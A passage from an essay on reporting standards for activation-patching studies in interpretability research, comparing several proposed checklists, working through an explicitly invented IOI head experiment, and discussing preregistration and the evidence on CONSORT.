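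- A while-on-treatment strategy scores the text up to the point where it breaks down.
- A treatment policy strategy uses the measurement whether or not the event occurred. This works for a logit difference, which exists whatever text the model goes on to write, but not for an answer that is missing.

Dropping the 20 unusable answers from the patched group would give a fall from 90% to 75%, but this compares two different sets of prompts. Unlike a clinical trial, a patching study can identify the members of the principal stratum, because it has both runs for every prompt.

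The summary also has to specify the weights. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, an extension of E9(R1) to cluster-randomised trials, adds this requirement because an average over individuals can differ from an average over clusters. If a patch has an effect of −0.5 on 90 prompts from one template and −1.5 on 10 prompts from another, the average effect is −0.6 over prompts and −1.0 over templates.

### Five proposals for interpretability

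Under Asiaee's four-item checklist, authors state the distributions of prompts and interventions with the score, and report a confidence sequence. If they sampled adaptively, they report the settings and confirm that they reweighted the results. If they scanned many components, they either correct for multiple comparisons or warn that the intervals are optimistic.

Kadu and colleagues focus on whether an experiment could have detected a rival explanation. Under their six items, authors record whether they fixed each analysis choice before or after seeing the data, save the internal states that the patches reached, and match the range of interventions before comparing designs. Authors also check fitted models on held-out measurements. To claim that one head's effect carries over when another head changes, they declare a margin, measure the numerical noise floor, and call the comparison unresolved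 if the effects are too close to that floor. The last item covers dependence between donors, and whether the unit of analysis is the head, prompt or template.

Under Lin and Liu's disclosure norm, the abstract states whether the claim is causal and names the identification strategy. The main text lists the assumptions, tests or stress-tests at least one, and explains how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want authors to state the estimand, the class of interventions and the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. For example, if ablating a circuit changes the model's answers, the result supports a claim about that ablation on the tested prompts, but it does not show that the circuit is the behaviour's only location.

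Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, 2026) want researchers to develop standards together on a public platform and revise them as evidence accumulates. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper found both partly correct, but differences in method had made the first two impossible to compare. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues also draft a ten-step audit for activation patching. It covers the hypothesis, code and data, prompts, corruption method, metric, patched components, unpatched baselines, reproduction of some results, sensitivity analyses and causal interpretation.

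Lan and colleagues illustrate the steps with an imagined study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. Its prompts and corruptions pass the audit, and its main plots can be reproduced. But the study measured only the probability of "urgent", and several components that looked important had no effect, or a negative one, on the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent". Lan and colleagues therefore reject the study's causal conclusion. Declaring the estimand would have exposed the problem earlier, because the claim was about the choice between two labels and the metric covered only one of them.

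The table compares four of the five proposals, leaving out the more general one by Joshi and colleagues. For Lan and colleagues, it uses the ten steps.

| Item | Asiaee | Kadu and colleagues | Lin and Liu | Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, patch and metric | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Confidence intervals | yes | partly | no | no |
| Dependence between prompts or donors | no | yes | no | no |
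| Multiple comparisons | yes | no | no | no |
| Date of analysis choices | no | yes | no | no |
| Other metrics or replacements | no | partly | partly | yes |
| Causal assumptions | no | partly | yes | partly |
| Number of discarded prompts | no | no | no | no |

All four groups in the table want authors to state their claims more exactly, and three of them want checks under changed conditions. The proposals mostly have different gaps. Asiaee acknowledges that confidence sequences address estimation and leave open whether the explanation captures the right causal structure. A researcher could follow Asiaee's checklist and still get a precise estimate from a misleading patch, or follow Lin and Liu, list every assumption, and test the circuit on only five prompts. The missing count of discarded prompts is the easiest gap to fill, because CONSORT's participant diagram already provides the format.

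### A model report for an invented study

A short report can include all of these items. In this invented example, a team wants to know whether head 7 in layer 6 of a small language model carries the identity of the repeated name in IOI prompts.

> The estimand is the mean change in logit difference when a matched counterfactual activation replaces the head's output in the clean run and later layers recompute. The population is all prompts that the team's name list can produce in 300 sentence frames extracted from news articles, with equal weight for each frame, including prompts that the model answers wrongly. The team first screened all 144 heads on 200 prompts from ten other frames, trying two metrics and three replacements, and chose the five heads with the largest effects. It then registered the analysis publicly, drew 20 of the 300 frames at random and generated 30 prompts from each.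 Before any run, it excluded 24 of these 600 prompts because a name took up more than one token, as the registered rules required. It patched and analysed the other 576. The unpatched model answered 92 of them wrongly, and no run failed. The mean effect was −1.10 logits, with a 99% interval of −1.39 to −0.81. The interval treats the 20 frame averages as the data and allows for tests of five heads. Frame averages ranged from −1.9 to −0.3. Three of the five heads had intervals entirely below the registered minimum effect of −0.1, and the other two intervals included zero. In the screening data, this head's effect had been −1.58. Without the 92 wrong answers, the new estimate would be −1.22. The team made one change to the plan, reducing the batch size after a memory error. Fifty prompts run at both sizes differed by at most 0.0004 logits.

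The team also reports every replacement that it registered.

| Replacement | Mean effect | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Matched counterfactual (main analysis) | −1.10 | −1.39 to −0.81 |
| Mean over 500 reference prompts | −0.62 | −0.88 to −0.36 |
| Optimal constant, fitted on screening prompts | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.06 |

The head's output can change the model's preference between the names, so it carries information about which name occurs twice. The experiment does not show that the model depends on this information, because replacing the output with a fixed one did little or no measurable damage. The causal claim assumes that the counterfactual activates no pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts, which the team did not test. The team also did not patch the head together with others, so it can't rule out that another head acts as a backup.

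If the standard deviation across individual prompts were 0.90, treating all 576 as independent instead of grouping them by frame would give an interval of −1.20 to −1.00, about a third as wide. The estimate shrank in size from −1.58 to −1.10, which is normal for a head chosen because its first estimate was large. A claim about a whole circuit would need one more entry, such as the circuit's overlap across bootstrap resamples, for which Méloux and colleagues tentatively proposed a threshold of 0.8.

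### Freedom to explore

Much interpretability research is exploratory, and researchers would find less if they had to register every patch. Lan and colleagues respond to the objection that the field is too young to standardize by arguing that early drafts of standards will reveal where researchers disagree. They also advise against trusting any audit system until people have tested it in practice.

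Most of the conflict disappears if the rules apply only to confirmatory claims. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recommends this for experiments on language model behaviour. Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers can explore freely if they label the results as exploratory, and can then test the most interesting ones in a registered follow-up. In the invented study, screening 144 heads was exploratory and the run on 20 new frames was confirmatory.

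*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of how different models represent the same data, gives workable definitions of exploratory and post hoc analyses. An analysis is exploratory if it had no decision rule fixed in advance, and post hoc if the researchers formulated the claim after seeing the result. The paper presents both kinds of analysis as descriptions rather than tests, and it lists the outcome of every registered prediction, including those that failed.

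### Preregistration when a rerun takes minutes

Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more useful when experiments are cheap to run, because researchers can try many versions and report the one that worked. Vaccaro was replying to some economists who had argued that preregistration is pointless for an experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. In a simulation with 2430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis choices, Vaccaro measured anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Publishing the code would not solve the problem, because others could repeat the final version but not see which versions came before it.

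The value of a registration depends on when it was made. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives a frozen plan's hash, a code computed from the file's contents, but acknowledges that only a private repository records the date. Readers can check that a copy matches the plan but can't independently confirm when the plan was frozen. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) used a public registry, but its registration discloses that one model's accuracy on two benchmarks was already known.

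Patching the same prompts again gives the same effects, so a registered experiment on prompts the team has already run can't confirm the earlier result. The team needs new prompts, and can prevent a secret trial run by generating them from a public random number released only after registration.

Testing on new prompts doesn't protect against a search for a favourable estimand. A researcher could try 30 combinations of metric and replacement on thousands of prompts, register the one with the largest effect and confirm it on new prompts. The result would be true of that combination but misleading about the component. Vaccaro's template therefore includes the history of pilot tests, such as how many prompts and models the researchers tried. Nobody can verify that history completely, so reporting several standard replacements is a useful second safeguard.

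Registration has at least made failures visible in some interpretability work. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) counts its registered predictions as passed, failed or impossible to score, and sets aside three random seeds for a later replication. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) reports a result opposite to its prediction. Kadu and colleagues disclose that two registered hypotheses failed and that the control comparison in their IOI replication is unresolved.

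### Did CONSORT improve reporting?

Authors can complete a checklist without changing anything about the experiment. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and Lin and Liu concede that sections on assumptions could become a formality. Medicine has the longest record of evidence on whether such rules help. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than trials in other journals.

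This is good evidence of an association, but Hopewell and colleagues say it can't prove CONSORT caused the difference. Journals that endorse CONSORT may have stricter editors or attract more careful researchers. Reporting has also improved over time, yet it remains inadequate almost three decades after CONSORT's first version. Vaccaro describes similar evidence for preregistration in psychology, where registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, although researchers who register their studies may differ from those who don't.

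Better reporting is different from better research, and Hopewell and colleagues say that CONSORT is not a tool for rating a trial's quality. Disclosing that a patching study used ten templates does not make its results more precise, but a reader who knows this and has the ten template means can calculate the correct interval.
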